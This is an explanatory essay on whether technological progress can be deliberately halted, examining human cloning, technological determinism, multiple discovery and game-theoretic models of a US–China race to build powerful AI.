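# Can technological progress be halted? The argument, the historical record and what follows for dangerous AI

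## What counts as halting a technology

Halting a technology means stopping its development everywhere that matters, either for a stated time or permanently. People have long disagreed about whether this can be done deliberately to a useful technology that somebody wants. Some argue that inventions arrive once the knowledge behind them is in place, so a government or company that declines to build one merely leaves it to a competitor. Opponents point to weapons, experiments and machines that people knew how to pursue but did not.

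Much of the present argument is about artificial intelligence (AI). Some researchers think that future AI systems could cause a catastrophe as large as human extinction, and want development slowed or stopped until someone can show that such systems are controllable. A common reply is that nobody could make a stop last. This debate is older than today's AI systems. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy published an essay, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", that proposed "relinquishment": "to limit development of the technologies that are too dangerous". Matthijs Maas, who quotes Joy in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), prefers the word "restraint", meaning a decision not to develop, deploy or use a technology that an actor could pursue and has reason to want. He reserves the word for decisions with no end date.

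The two sides often mean different things by stopping a technology. A country that bans the sale of a drug has stopped something, and so has a laboratory that drops a line of experiments, but the drug still exists and the experiments might not have led anywhere.

### Stages and forms

Technologies come into the world in steps, and people can step in at any of them.

| Stage | What people do | What survives a stop at this stage |
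|---|---|---|
| Research | Find out whether and how something could work | What they already know |
| Development | Build a working version | The knowledge of how to build it |
| Testing | Try it under realistic conditions | Untested versions and their designs |
| Deployment | Sell it or put it into service | A working product in its maker's hands |
| Use | Employ it for its purpose | The whole stock, ready for use |
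| Spread | Pass it on to others, or let them copy it | Everything the first holders have |

The later a technology is halted between research and use, the easier the halt is to undo. An army that has promised not to use a weapon can reverse that decision within hours if the weapon is in storage. Stopping research leaves the least to build on later, but it is hard to target, because researchers seldom know in advance which finding will lead to the technology they fear.

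Stops also differ in form. A permanent ban has no end date, while a moratorium, or pause, is meant to end on a fixed date or once some condition is met. Pacing is weaker than either, because development continues, only more slowly. An AI company that delays training its next model while its rivals carry on is pacing at most. Very often, people abandon a project for reasons unrelated to its dangers, such as cost, a better alternative or a quarrel between ministries. Maas, who has collected dozens of cases, sorts them into technologies that were delayed, those that people started and then dropped, and those that never got past the planning stage. In one case of delay, by his account, nobody pursued mechanised sawmills in England for centuries because people wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

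Ordinary regulation is hard to place among these forms. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists things the United States regulates strictly, from new drugs and nuclear power to hair styling, and concludes that humanity can clearly impede technological progress. But impeding a technology falls far short of halting it, and hair styling continues under licensing. Uranium enrichment is a better example from the page, because private companies may not do it without government oversight, however useful the cheap energy would be. Even so, enrichment continues, and the rule only governs who may do it and under what supervision.

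### Questions to put to a claimed halt

Three questions clear up most of the confusion:

- What exactly stopped?
- Where did it stop?
- For how long?

A fourth, harder question is whether anyone would have built the technology otherwise (the counterfactual test). If it was useless or ruinously expensive, its absence is not evidence that people can hold back from something they want.

The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, from the research group AI Impacts, uses a strict version of this test. It collects cases in which an actor could have expected substantial value from a technology but passed it up because of harms that would not have fallen directly on that actor. This excludes bad investments and acts of self-preservation. Oddly, a developer who stopped because they were convinced that a very powerful AI would kill its own builders would not qualify, but one who did not believe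 in the danger and stopped under pressure from people who did would.

Motives are difficult to establish after the fact, and it is easy to mistake a choice not to use a technology for a technical limit, or the reverse. Maas worries most about the first mistake, which leads to excessive pessimism. People remember failed arms control but forget weapons that nobody built, and later readers tend to assume that those weapons could never have worked. His warning is fair, but his own list shows the risk of the second mistake. It includes electric cars, which held a large share of the American market in the 1900s and then lost it, he says, because drivers came to see petrol cars as more masculine and better suited to touring. The shorter range of batteries would explain much the same decline without any cultural preference. Telling such explanations apart requires knowing whether anyone was able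 to build the technology, whether anyone would have paid for it, and what reasons people gave at the time.

### A worked example: human cloning

Scientists have cloned mammals from embryonic cells since the mid-1980s and from adult body cells since 1996, but no one has confirmed the birth of a cloned human. This looks like a rather impressive halt.

The usual way to clone an animal is somatic cell nuclear transfer. A scientist removes the nucleus, which holds nearly all the DNA, from an egg, replaces it with the nucleus of a body cell from the animal to be copied, and starts the egg dividing with an electric pulse. The embryo then goes into a surrogate mother. Ian Wilmut's team at the Roslin Institute in Scotland did this with 277 sheep eggs. Twenty-nine of them began to grow as embryos, and one became a healthy lamb, Dolly (Takala and Häyry, 2025, *The Scope and Nature of the Inquiry*).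 Within a year of the news, fourteen countries had legal bans on human cloning, including Germany, Brazil and the United Kingdom, and more than thirty others followed over the next few years.

Several people said they would clone humans regardless, as the Stanford law professor Henry Greely recounts in *Human reproductive cloning* (2020). The physicist Richard Seed announced plans and seems to have done nothing. Two fertility doctors, Severino Antinori and Panayiotis Zavos, claimed to have started cloned pregnancies but never reported a birth. The Raëlians, a religious group who believed that aliens had told them to clone people, ran a laboratory in West Virginia until the Food and Drug Administration stopped it. Their company, Clonaid, then announced a cloned baby in December 2002 and claimed fourteen clones by 2004, but did not let anyone test the children independently.

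Much less stopped than the word "cloning" suggests, because both research and development continued. Shoukhrat Mitalipov's team in Oregon, which had already used more than 15,000 monkey eggs, cloned human embryos in 2013 to obtain stem cells, and other laboratories soon repeated the work. In January 2018 a Chinese group reported the first monkeys cloned by nuclear transfer, with two live births from about 80 embryos. A 2024 paper, *Reprogramming mechanism dissection and trophoblast replacement application*, describes a cloned rhesus monkey that was still alive at 17 months. The researchers produced it by moving the inner cells of a cloned embryo into an ordinary embryo's outer layer, which helps to form the placenta. Companies now sell cloned pets and livestock. As far as anyone can show, no cloned child has been born, and Greely knew of no one who had even placed one of the new cloned human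 embryos in a womb.

People use the word "cloning" loosely, which makes this harder to follow. In July 2026 the longevity entrepreneur Bryan Johnson said he had cloned himself "as a newborn". Landymore (2026) pointed out in *Bryan Johnson Says He's Cloned Himself "As a Newborn"* that Johnson had actually made stem cells from his own adult cells.

Human cloning appears to have been halted everywhere, but the law can't fully explain this because many countries never passed a ban. In March 2005 the UN General Assembly called on all states to prohibit human cloning, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions, but the declaration is not binding. China added prison terms for implanting cloned human embryos only in 2021. The public record also cannot rule out a birth that the family and doctors kept secret.

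The halt to human reproductive cloning has lasted thirteen years at most, and perhaps eight. Counting from Dolly would give about thirty, but for most of the first two decades nobody could have cloned a person, so those years don't count as restraint. Until 2013 cloned human embryos died too early even to yield stem cells, and until 2018 no one had brought a monkey to birth by the method used for Dolly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cloning* notes that reproductive cloning of mammals has become routine in several countries, and gives this as a reason to believe that humans will be cloned eventually.

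**Would it have happened otherwise?** Greely called the absence of new attempts a real mystery. There are still grieving parents, ambitious scientists and self-absorbed billionaires who might want human clones. But the practical case for cloning people has always been weak, and it weakened further in 2006, when Shinya Yamanaka turned ordinary adult mouse cells into something like embryonic stem cells. The method worked on human cells a year later, so laboratories that had wanted cloned embryos for their stem cells no longer needed them. In Live Science's *Why haven't we cloned a human yet?*, Greely said he saw no good reason to make human clones and suggested that the field had lost its glamour to gene editing.

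Some demand for human cloning may remain. Futurism's *Meat Space* cites an MIT Technology Review investigation, which reported that the founders of a startup, R3 Bio, want to grow "brainless clones" of the human body. In a statement quoted in Silicon Canals' *Silicon Valley startup backed by Tim Draper pitches growing brainless human clones*, the company called allegations that it intends to create human clones "categorically false". Futurism also notes that scientists have so far cloned primates only from fetal cells. Cloning a living adult, which a billionaire who wanted a copy of himself would need, may not yet be possible.

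Safety is the main barrier to human cloning, according to Sathana Dushyanthen's *Thirty years after Dolly, cloning is not what we expected*, published in Pearls and Irritations. Livestock breeders put up with the same failures, but in humans they are intolerable because the losses would fall on surrogate mothers and children, and hardly at all on the cloner. This makes safety the right kind of reason by AI Impacts' standard, rather than a case of the technology not working. The standard also requires giving up substantial value, and here the case looks weak. Widespread disapproval did not stop the Chinese scientist He Jiankui, who thought the related technique of gene editing would bring him glory, from editing embryos. He announced the birth of two babies from them in 2018 and later went to prison for three years. Human cloning is probably absent because of both moral objection and lack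 of interest, though nobody has measured how much each contributes.

### Progress, a technology, a capability

In the early 2000s, when 24 countries had laws against producing babies by cloning, MIT Technology Review ran an article titled *Cloning Can't Be Stopped*. Whether the title was right depends on what "cloning" means. Cell biology continued, and so did nuclear transfer, which is now a commercial service for pet owners, but no cloned child has been born.

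"Progress cannot be stopped" can mean at least three things. The claim may be about progress in general, one technology, or one capability, which is a particular thing the technology would let people do. It does not follow from thousands of years of general progress that every capability will arrive, or from the absence of cloned babies that anyone could have stopped cell biology. Both sides of the AI debate mix up these meanings. People who say AI cannot be stopped often mean the whole field, including the software already in offices and phones. *Can a technology really be stopped?* makes a much narrower proposal, which would forbid work on more capable systems but leave present chatbots running and make exceptions for medical AI under oversight. How much else could continue would depend on verification, meaning outside checks that nobody is using AI chips for forbidden work.

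Where such a line could fall depends on how developers make frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models at a given time. They start with a neural network, essentially a huge collection of adjustable numbers called parameters. They feed it enormous amounts of data, such as text, images and computer code, and have it predict what comes next. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce the errors slightly. Further training rewards the model for useful answers and completed tasks. All this takes large numbers of specialised chips running for weeks or months in data centres. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in this process. It is written as a power of ten, so 10^26 operations is a one followed by 26 zeros. Better algorithms or data can produce the same ability with less compute, so limiting compute does not set a fixed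 limit on what models can do. The finished model is a file. If the developer publishes it as an open-weight model, anyone with suitable hardware can run it, and nobody can recall it.

A dangerous capability is something an AI system can do that could cause mass harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon or automating AI research without oversight. It tends to come from the same training that makes the model good at legitimate biology or programming, rather than being added separately, and developers may learn of it only when they test the finished model. Human cloning requires a distinct physical act, placing the embryo in a womb, that lawmakers can specifically prohibit and a doctor can refuse to perform. An AI developer who waits until testing may find that the capability already exists in a model stored on the company's servers.

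## The argument that progress cannot be stopped

Hardly anyone believes that every possible invention must appear. When people call a technology unstoppable, they usually have a more limited argument in mind, with four premises:

1. The technology is feasible.
2. It benefits whoever has it.
3. Many actors could build it.
4. Nothing will restrain all of them for ever.

Therefore, someone will build it.

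The conclusion that progress cannot be stopped does not strictly follow. A technology is developed only if somebody is able, willing and unrestrained at the same time, and its benefit may shrink before the last restraint fails. Something like this happened with human cloning once laboratories could make stem cells without cloned embryos. This gap in the argument hardly matters if the benefit stays large, so the argument's strength depends heavily on how large the benefit is and how long it lasts.

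The founders of Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate the whole economy, give the fullest recent version of this argument for the case of AI. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) liken humanity to a stream that eventually reaches the valley floor despite any barriers people put in its way. They expect "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order", whatever anyone chooses.

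### Technological determinism

The general view behind this argument is technological determinism, the belief that technology develops by its own logic and that human choices barely alter its course. The American economist Robert Heilbroner defended a careful version of it in his 1967 essay "Do Machines Make History?" He argued that inventions come in a fairly fixed order because each one needs the knowledge and workshop skills that earlier ones supply. But he limited determinism to a period when markets have unleashed technical change and the institutions that could guide it are still weak. Determinism could therefore stop applying to a society, though people who use the idea today tend to leave this out.

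The French sociologist Jacques Ellul was gloomier. He used the word "technique" for the pursuit of the most efficient method in every area of life, and believed that people who have committed themselves to efficiency have little left to decide. The political theorist Langdon Winner examined this tradition critically in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). He took seriously the feeling that technology is out of control, and traced it to people who adopt new systems without much thought and then adjust their lives and laws to fit. If he was right, people's choices could still make a difference, but they seldom try to choose.

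From the 1980s, historians and sociologists answered the determinists with detailed studies of how particular machines were developed. They found rival designs, dead ends and inventors who did not know what they were making, and concluded that people shape technology throughout its development. Allan Dafoe, who now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, was a doctoral student in one of their departments. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, in 2025 that his teachers dismissed determinism as a straw man. He thinks the two camps mostly studied technology at different scales. Scholars who read letters and meeting notes see people making decisions, while those who compare centuries see patterns that no one chose. Both can be right, because different causes can matter at different scales.

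This is sensible, but it does not settle whether a halt is possible. A worldwide ban on one technology is a much larger event than a quarrel in a workshop and a much smaller one than the rise of industry.

### Feasibility and the completion conjecture

Calling a technology feasible can mean that the laws of nature allow it, or that somebody could build it with the tools and money at hand. The best-known claim about what nature allows is the "technological completion conjecture", from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* (2009). He conjectures that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", humanity will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology".

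People often repeat the conjecture loosely. The EA Forum reference entry *Technological completion conjecture* describes it as covering "all possible technological capabilities allowed by the laws of physics", which would include many useless ones. Bostrom is more careful. He leaves open when and in what order capabilities arrive, and points out that having a capability does not mean using it.

He expects completion because neglected capabilities get developed anyway. Researchers may stumble on an indirect route, or better instruments and theories may make the direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. He also names two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be too difficult even for endless effort, or people might never develop one that they could have developed, even though research in general continues. Supporters of a ban on one dangerous technology hope for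 the second outcome, so citing the conjecture against them assumes the point in dispute.

Bostrom's reasoning concerns research that nobody prioritizes, which differs from research that states actively police. But he identifies a real difficulty for any narrow ban, because the science around the banned step continues and makes that step easier.

Confident predictions about what somebody could soon build have often been wrong. In *The myth of technological inevitability* (2024), Karpf reviewed *Wired* magazine's coverage of human cloning between 1997 and 2002. Richard Seed, a physicist whose cloning plans came to nothing, wrote there in 1998, "There's no way you can stop science." A cover story in February 2001 predicted a human clone within twelve months. The president of Infigen, an animal cloning company that lost a patent dispute in 2003 and closed, told the magazine that cloning a human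 was "too bloody easy" and that somebody was surely doing it already.

Karpf blames the myth of the rogue genius for the belief that progress cannot be stopped. In reality, cloning would take a laboratory, a lot of money and a team willing to lie to their ethics board and end their careers. He is persuasive about universities, but his explanation fits AI poorly. Large companies build frontier models openly, with enormous private investment, and their engineers don't risk their careers by taking part.

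In 2025, some people still doubted that present methods could produce very capable AI. Morrison (2025), a novelist, argued that language models had reached a dead end and might be abandoned like London's battery-powered taxis, which their operators launched in 1897 and scrapped within two years. Progress since then has made that part of his argument out of date.

### Advantage and competition

In a 2015 paper, Dafoe proposed a mechanism that could produce determinism without assuming that technology has a will of its own. One group adopts a technology that makes it richer or stronger in war. Its neighbours may prefer to do without the technology, but they face a rival that can outsell or conquer them. They either adopt it too or lose their resources to those who did. Over time, the societies that remain are the ones that adopted. An old reply to determinism is that technology merely opens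 a door. Dafoe's answer, which he repeated to 80,000 Hours, is that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

His main example is Japan. The Tokugawa shoguns brought gun-making under central control and paid gunsmiths not to make guns, and Dafoe believes that the country lost the technology for roughly 200 years. "Lost" is too strong, because the historian David Howell has shown that peasants kept large numbers of old matchlocks to scare animals off their crops. But Japan certainly fell far behind. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived in steam-powered warships, demonstrated his cannon and promised to come back with more ships. After fifteen years of upheaval, a new government set out to learn all it could about Western industry.

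Perry could do this because the United States already had steamships. Competition of this kind explains why a technology spreads once somebody has it, but it does much less to explain why anybody must build it first. If a halt held everywhere, no country would have the new technology to use against others. Dafoe answers that people act on what they anticipate. Governments imagine what a rival might do and act before it happens, just as aircraft designers test wings in wind tunnels instead of waiting for crashes. This is surely true of governments, but it also means that the pressure comes partly from what they believe about their rivals, which inspections and agreements can change.

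The pressure to adopt new technology also varies. Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that countries adopt new technology to avoid being open to attack or coercion, and that the structure of the international system determines how strongly leaders feel this pressure. Rob Wiblin, interviewing Dafoe for 80,000 Hours, objected that Britain has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, so fear of invasion does not shape its housing policy. Dafoe agreed that military competition has declined a lot, though he thinks the fear of falling behind an adversary still influences domestic politics.

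How much a technology benefits its owner also depends on how other people respond to it. In 2002 Bostrom judged that it is probably impossible to prevent a feasible technology from being developed if it has large commercial potential. The physicist Michael Nielsen replied in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024) that commercial potential is not fixed. He thinks public opposition has probably stopped or long delayed certain kinds of nuclear technology by making them too expensive to develop. A determinist can say that those technologies then no longer had large commercial potential, but that was because of the opposition.

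Barnett and colleagues limit their claim to avoid such cases. They say that nuclear power had substitutes such as coal and gas, and that human cloning would take decades to give anyone a competitive edge. They claim only that nobody can forgo a technology with "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages". In *Technocalvinism*, a point-by-point rebuttal, Drago objects that this makes the theory unfalsifiable, since its defenders can always say that whatever people gave up was not decisive. The objection would be fair if they judged the advantage only afterwards, but anyone could answer it by listing the decisive technologies in advance. AI that can do any job would be on almost everybody's list, so it is a good test of the theory, though nobody knows the result yet.

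The historical examples Barnett and colleagues give are weaker evidence than they seem. Catholic monarchs failed to control the printing press, Britain failed to keep its industrial machinery from being copied abroad, and in the 1990s the United States failed to contain strong encryption. In all three cases the technology was already in use, and the authorities were trying to control who else got it or what people did with it. The examples show how hard it is to stop a technology from spreading, but not whether people can refrain from building one. On that question, Barnett and colleagues rely mostly on nuclear weapons.

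Some people deny that the most advanced AI offers any benefit to compete for. In response to claims about AI's great benefits, the If Anyone Builds It website argues that nobody can enjoy the power of a superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work) if it kills everyone. If a superintelligence would do so, a government that understood this would not race to build one. But a government that doubts the danger will still see a benefit worth competing for.

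### Many possible inventors

The evidence people cite most often for inevitability is multiple discovery, in which several people independently discover or invent the same thing at about the same time. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 cases. They had searched for parallel inventions made between 1420 and 1901, according to the technology writer Kelly (2010). Five men claimed to have invented the steamboat, and at least six claimed to have electrified the railway. Ogburn and Thomas asked, "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?"

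In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton went further, calling multiple discovery "the dominant pattern rather than a subsidiary one" (quoted by Barnett and colleagues). He thought many discoveries that seem to have a single author would have been multiple discoveries if other scientists hadn't dropped their projects when somebody else published first. He and Elinor Barber studied 264 multiple discoveries in detail.

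Two years later the historian of science Derek de Solla Price compared their figures with a simple model of chance. In the model, a thousand blindfolded men each reach at random for one of a thousand apples. The expected share of apples that exactly *k* men grab is 1/(*e* × *k*!), where *e* is about 2.718 and *k*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *k* (with 0! equal to 1).

| Independent discoverers | Apples in Price's model | Merton's cases |
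|---|---|---|
| 0 | 368 | unknown |
| 1 | 368 | outside his count |
| 2 | 184 | 179 |
| 3 | 61 | 51 |
| 4 | 15 | 17 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 or more | 1 | 11 |

The fit is good up to four discoverers. Beyond that Merton found more cases than chance would produce, so some discoveries were probably riper than others. The psychologist Dean Simonton later fitted similar curves to other lists and also favoured chance over the idea that discoveries are made when their time has come. Nobody can check the first row, but if the model is right, more than a third of the apples are still on the tree when the men have finished. Other people can pick them later, so the model is compatible with every discovery being made eventually, but not with each being made as soon as it is possible.

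Multiple discovery does show that individual inventors are replaceable. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France each worked out how to make aluminium by dissolving its oxide in molten cryolite and running a current through it. If Hall hadn't found the process, the world would still have got cheap aluminium from Héroult. Similarly, a researcher who leaves an AI company on principle will probably be replaced by someone else.

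Simultaneous inventions do not show that an invention would still appear if everyone were kept from pursuing it. Hall and Héroult worked under the same conditions. Both could read the chemical literature and get electricity, and neither was breaking a law. Removing one man leaves those conditions unchanged, whereas an effective worldwide ban changes them for every possible inventor at once, and no list of simultaneous inventions tests the effect of such a ban. If anything, these cases suggest that shared conditions matter a great deal, so changing them could change the result everywhere.

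In AI, the most important such condition has probably been cheap computing. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that the basic method for training neural networks was known for a long time but had little effect because computers were too expensive. Once they were cheap enough for any doctoral student to experiment, he thinks, somebody was bound to find out what the method could do. Bostrom's 2002 warning about bans concerned technologies that do not need rare materials or large manufacturing plants, but frontier AI currently needs chips from some of the most complicated factories in the world.

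### Path dependence

Lists of multiple discoveries are also limited because they include only things that somebody discovered. If six people had an idea and none of them built it, historians will find little trace of it. In hindsight, we can easily mistake the machines we have for the only ones we could have had. Collections of successful bans can have the opposite bias.

Economists use the term path dependence for cases where early events, some of them accidental, decide what people develop later. In *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, Clancy thinks it is strong but limited. New technologies are largely combinations of older ones, so there are more possibilities than anyone could explore, and the search is haphazard. The few technologies that get an early lead attract more users and research, and so pull further ahead. But the useful technologies may be a small share of those possible, and people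 can discover the same regularities of nature by many routes. He concludes that policy can strongly affect the timing, order and details of technologies, but that the major ones would probably appear in some form if history ran again. Dafoe is more sceptical about path dependence. He told 80,000 Hours that the winning technology usually won because of its costs and benefits, and that early investment in another would often have made little difference.

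Isolated societies are the closest thing we have to a rerun of history. Barnett and colleagues point out that the Aztecs and the Spanish, after more than 10,000 years apart, both had irrigation, street grids, currency, tax officials and standing armies. Drago's counterexample is the wheel. People in Mesoamerica put wheels on toys, and the Maya built raised roads, one of them more than sixty miles long and almost straight, yet they had no carts. The usual explanation is that they lacked strong draught animals, but as Drago points out, that does not explain why they had no wheelbarrows.

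The wheel is a good counterexample to the claim that inventions follow quickly once their prerequisites are in place. But it is not evidence of restraint, because nobody seems to have considered carts and rejected them. Much of the case against determinism has the same weakness. It shows that history could have gone differently, but not that anyone could have deliberately changed its course, which halting a technology would require.

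### Eventually and soon

"Nothing will restrain all of them for ever" is the easiest premise to accept, but we learn little from it. Suppose that each year there is a 1 per cent chance that somebody breaks a ban and builds the technology. The ban then has a 61 per cent chance of lasting fifty years, a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century and less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting five centuries. In general, if the yearly chance of failure is *p*, a ban survives *N* years with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, which falls towards zero however small *p* is. "Someone will build it eventually" is therefore true whether the yearly risk is 10 per cent or 0.1 per cent, but the ban's chance of lasting fifty years is about 1 in 200 at the higher risk and 95 per cent at the lower.

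The risk may also change over time. If it starts at 2 per cent a year and halves every twenty years, the ban has about a 45 per cent chance of never failing. The claim that nothing lasts for ever is therefore a prediction about whether restraint gets easier or harder with time.

Stopping AI may get harder over time, because computing gets cheaper and algorithms improve, so each year more people could do what only a few large companies can do now. Morrison cites two "AI winters", when disappointed governments and investors withdrew their money, as a sign that the technology can fail. But the field recovered both times, as a determinist would expect. However, the winters were not bans, and some researchers kept working throughout.

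The main reason to expect halting progress to get easier is that people might become better at acting together. In *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, the AI researcher accuses the Mechanize founders of ignoring this. He grants that humanity is not a very coordinated agent at present, but he sees a trend towards coordination, and says a civilisation that acted deliberately could choose which technologies to develop. Nobody knows how quickly that might happen, and it would have to outpace the fall in the cost of computing.

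A ban can also be worth having when some people break it. Nielsen compares bans to the locks on his house, which would not stop a determined burglar but are still useful. Whether the comparison holds depends on how much damage one violation can do. In a 2002 paper, Bostrom contrasted chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, where imperfect enforcement may be enough, with self-replicating machines, where a single breach could be fatal. People who fear superintelligence put it in the second group, so for them a ban that reduces the number of attempts without preventing them all only delays the danger.

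The two sides disagree less about timing than their language suggests. Barnett and colleagues concede that delay may be possible. Judging by the chip company Nvidia's revenue, they estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, two years before OpenAI trained GPT-4. That gap is short, but nobody was trying to lengthen it. Drago argues that people shortened it, because Google published the design behind today's language models when secrecy might have been more profitable, and OpenAI began as a non-profit with donors who expected no return. If such choices brought AI forward by years, other choices might have delayed it by years, and perhaps still could.

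### Belief in inevitability

Critics also accuse determinists of helping to bring about what they predict. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) opens by quoting the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, who wrote that when influential people think technology drives history, their belief "has real consequences" even if they are wrong. Someone who is sure a rival will build a weapon has a reason to build it first, and the rival can reason the same way.

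The essay's example is the letter about uranium bombs that Albert Einstein signed and sent to President Roosevelt in August 1939. It treats the letter as the start of a race against Germany, which never made a sustained effort to build the bomb. The letter probably mattered less than the essay suggests. Roosevelt's first uranium committee spent only $6,000 on experiments, and the large American programme came after a British report in 1941. But the British also feared a German bomb, so a mistaken belief about a rival drove much of the work.

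Karpf also objects that calling something inevitable changes the question from "if" to "when", so its supporters no longer have to explain why anybody should want it. He gives the example of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who by Karpf's account treats human-level AI as nearly certain and suggests that someone else will build it if OpenAI does not. Drago likens the attitude to John Calvin's doctrine that God has already decided who is saved, because it frees people from blame for what they do. Mechanize's essay ends with a job advertisement, and Drago argues that the company would not need to recruit anyone if full automation were certain.

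The jibe about recruitment is funny but a weak objection. The Mechanize founders think that automation will come anyway and that sooner is better, so it is consistent for them to hire people to speed it up. Their commercial interest in the conclusion is still a reason to check their argument carefully. The same goes for Drago, who co-founded the company Workshop Labs and wants the industry to build AI that assists workers.

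Determinists can better answer the main charge by arguing that if competition really does select those who adopt a technology, people who stop believing in inevitability will lose to those who carry on. Telling people they are free to choose may then do harm. Dafoe warned in the 80,000 Hours interview against giving people who want to shape history "a naive model of what's possible", because they will spend their effort on changes that the system fully counteracts.

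Human cloning is a difficult case for both sides. Prominent people said for years that it was inevitable, and it did not happen. This counts against determinism, but it also shows that widespread belief in a technology's inevitability is not enough to produce it. The belief seems to matter most when developers fear a rival and expect a large reward, as AI companies do.

### Who makes the argument about AI

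Few public figures defend determinism as openly as the Mechanize founders do, but many take the arrival of powerful AI for granted. Technology and Society gives the example of the American senator Bernie Sanders, who released a video in October 2025 called "AI could wipe out the working class". Sanders describes AI as a force about to transform the country, and proposes a 32-hour working week and higher taxes on the rich to deal with the effects. He thinks politics can decide who benefits, so he is hardly a fatalist, but his remedies are for a society in which the technology has already arrived.

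People who reject the argument disagree about what should happen instead. Drago hopes that developers can steer AI towards tools that keep people employed, as governments steered energy towards wind and solar power by subsidising them before they could compete. He does not want to halt AI. The If Anyone Builds It website wants a ban and holds that the obstacle to one is ignorance of the danger.

Others want to slow AI development. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) introduce a podcast interview about "Plan A", under which the United States and China would agree to do so. The plan's supporters think the pace can be controlled, but they still describe a future in which machines do most of the work. The economy would roughly double every year, and only 8 per cent of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s.

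## Competition and the cost of stopping alone

The most common objection to any halt is that whoever stops loses to whoever continues. An agreement between the United States and China to slow AI down would have to overcome this objection. A few numbers can show when it holds.

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Suppose that countries A and B must each choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to pause work on more powerful AI or race ahead. In each cell below, the first number is how good the outcome is for A and the second is how good it is for B. Here, racing while the other side pauses pays 4:

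| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here it pays only 2, and everything else is the same:

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

When racing alone gives 4, A should race whatever B does. If B pauses, racing gives A 4 instead of 3, and if B races, it gives A 1 instead of 0. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 1, although each would have got 3 if both had paused. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed in the 1950s. RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) retells the original story, in which two captured partners in crime can each keep silent or betray the other in the hope of going free.

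When the payoff for racing alone is 2, A does best to copy B. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story in which hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. Pausing together and racing together are both stable, because neither side gains by switching alone. A's best choice therefore depends on the probability *q* that B pauses.

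- Pausing gives A 3*q* + 0(1 − *q*) = 3*q* on average.
- Racing gives A 2*q* + 1(1 − *q*) = 1 + *q* on average.

Pausing is better for A when 3*q* is more than 1 + *q*, so when *q* is above one half. This threshold depends on the payoffs. If the payoff from racing alone were 2.5, the threshold would be two-thirds. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing gives 4*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + 3*q*, which is always more than 3*q*, so A would race even if it were certain that B would pause.

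People who disagree about AI races largely disagree about which payoff table applies. Those who think that nobody can stop usually have the prisoner's dilemma in mind. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* quotes a commentator who writes, "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button." Critics of this view doubt that a lone racer would win anything worth having. The answer matters for policy because reassurance can be enough to end the race if it is a stag hunt, while in a prisoner's dilemma somebody has to change the payoffs, for example by punishing whoever races.

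### What a lone racer would win

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Katja Grace, 2022) gives an example in which changing one number turns an arms race into a game where each side should copy the other. Building a powerful AI uses 1 unit, and a side that builds alone takes all 10 of the other side's units. But if either side builds, the AI might destroy everything, and both would lose their 10 units. If the chance of that is zero, the game is an ordinary arms race, but at 50 per cent, building alone loses 1 unit on average, so each side should build only if the other does.

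With her numbers, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when the chance of destruction is below 45 per cent and a stag hunt when it is between 45 and 90 per cent. Above 90 per cent, neither side should build even if the other does. Cooperation can still be hard in the stag hunt, because at a 50 per cent chance of destruction a player should hold back only if the other is at least 80 per cent likely to do so.

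Grace stresses that she made the numbers up, and in them extinction counts as no worse than robbery. If extinction is ten times worse, the game stops being a prisoner's dilemma at a risk of about 8 per cent instead of 45. With that weighting, a player facing a 50 per cent risk should hold back even if there is only an 8 per cent chance that the other will. So two governments that agree about the danger can still be in different games, if one cares much more about losing to its rival than about everybody dying.

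Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, put the risk of extinction close to certainty. Their *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?* calls AI development "a race to suicide" that informed governments would want a treaty to end. They concede that some state might gamble if it believed AI had a 95 per cent chance of making its developer rich and powerful and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. At 5 per cent, Grace's game is a prisoner's dilemma under either valuation of extinction. One government that believed those odds would therefore be enough to cause trouble, so Yudkowsky and Soares want monitoring and enforcement as well as persuasion.

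With a lower risk, the case for pausing becomes a closer calculation. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, assume a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if the winner raced and none if it paused. They measure the cost of a catastrophe against the benefit of winning safely. For two evenly matched states, with little uncertainty about the technology and a winner who takes everything, their formulas imply the following:

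| Cost of a catastrophe, as a multiple of a safe win | What each state should do |
|---|---|
| Below about 1.6 | Race |
| From about 1.6 to 8.9 | Copy the other |
| Above about 8.9 | Pause, even if the other races |

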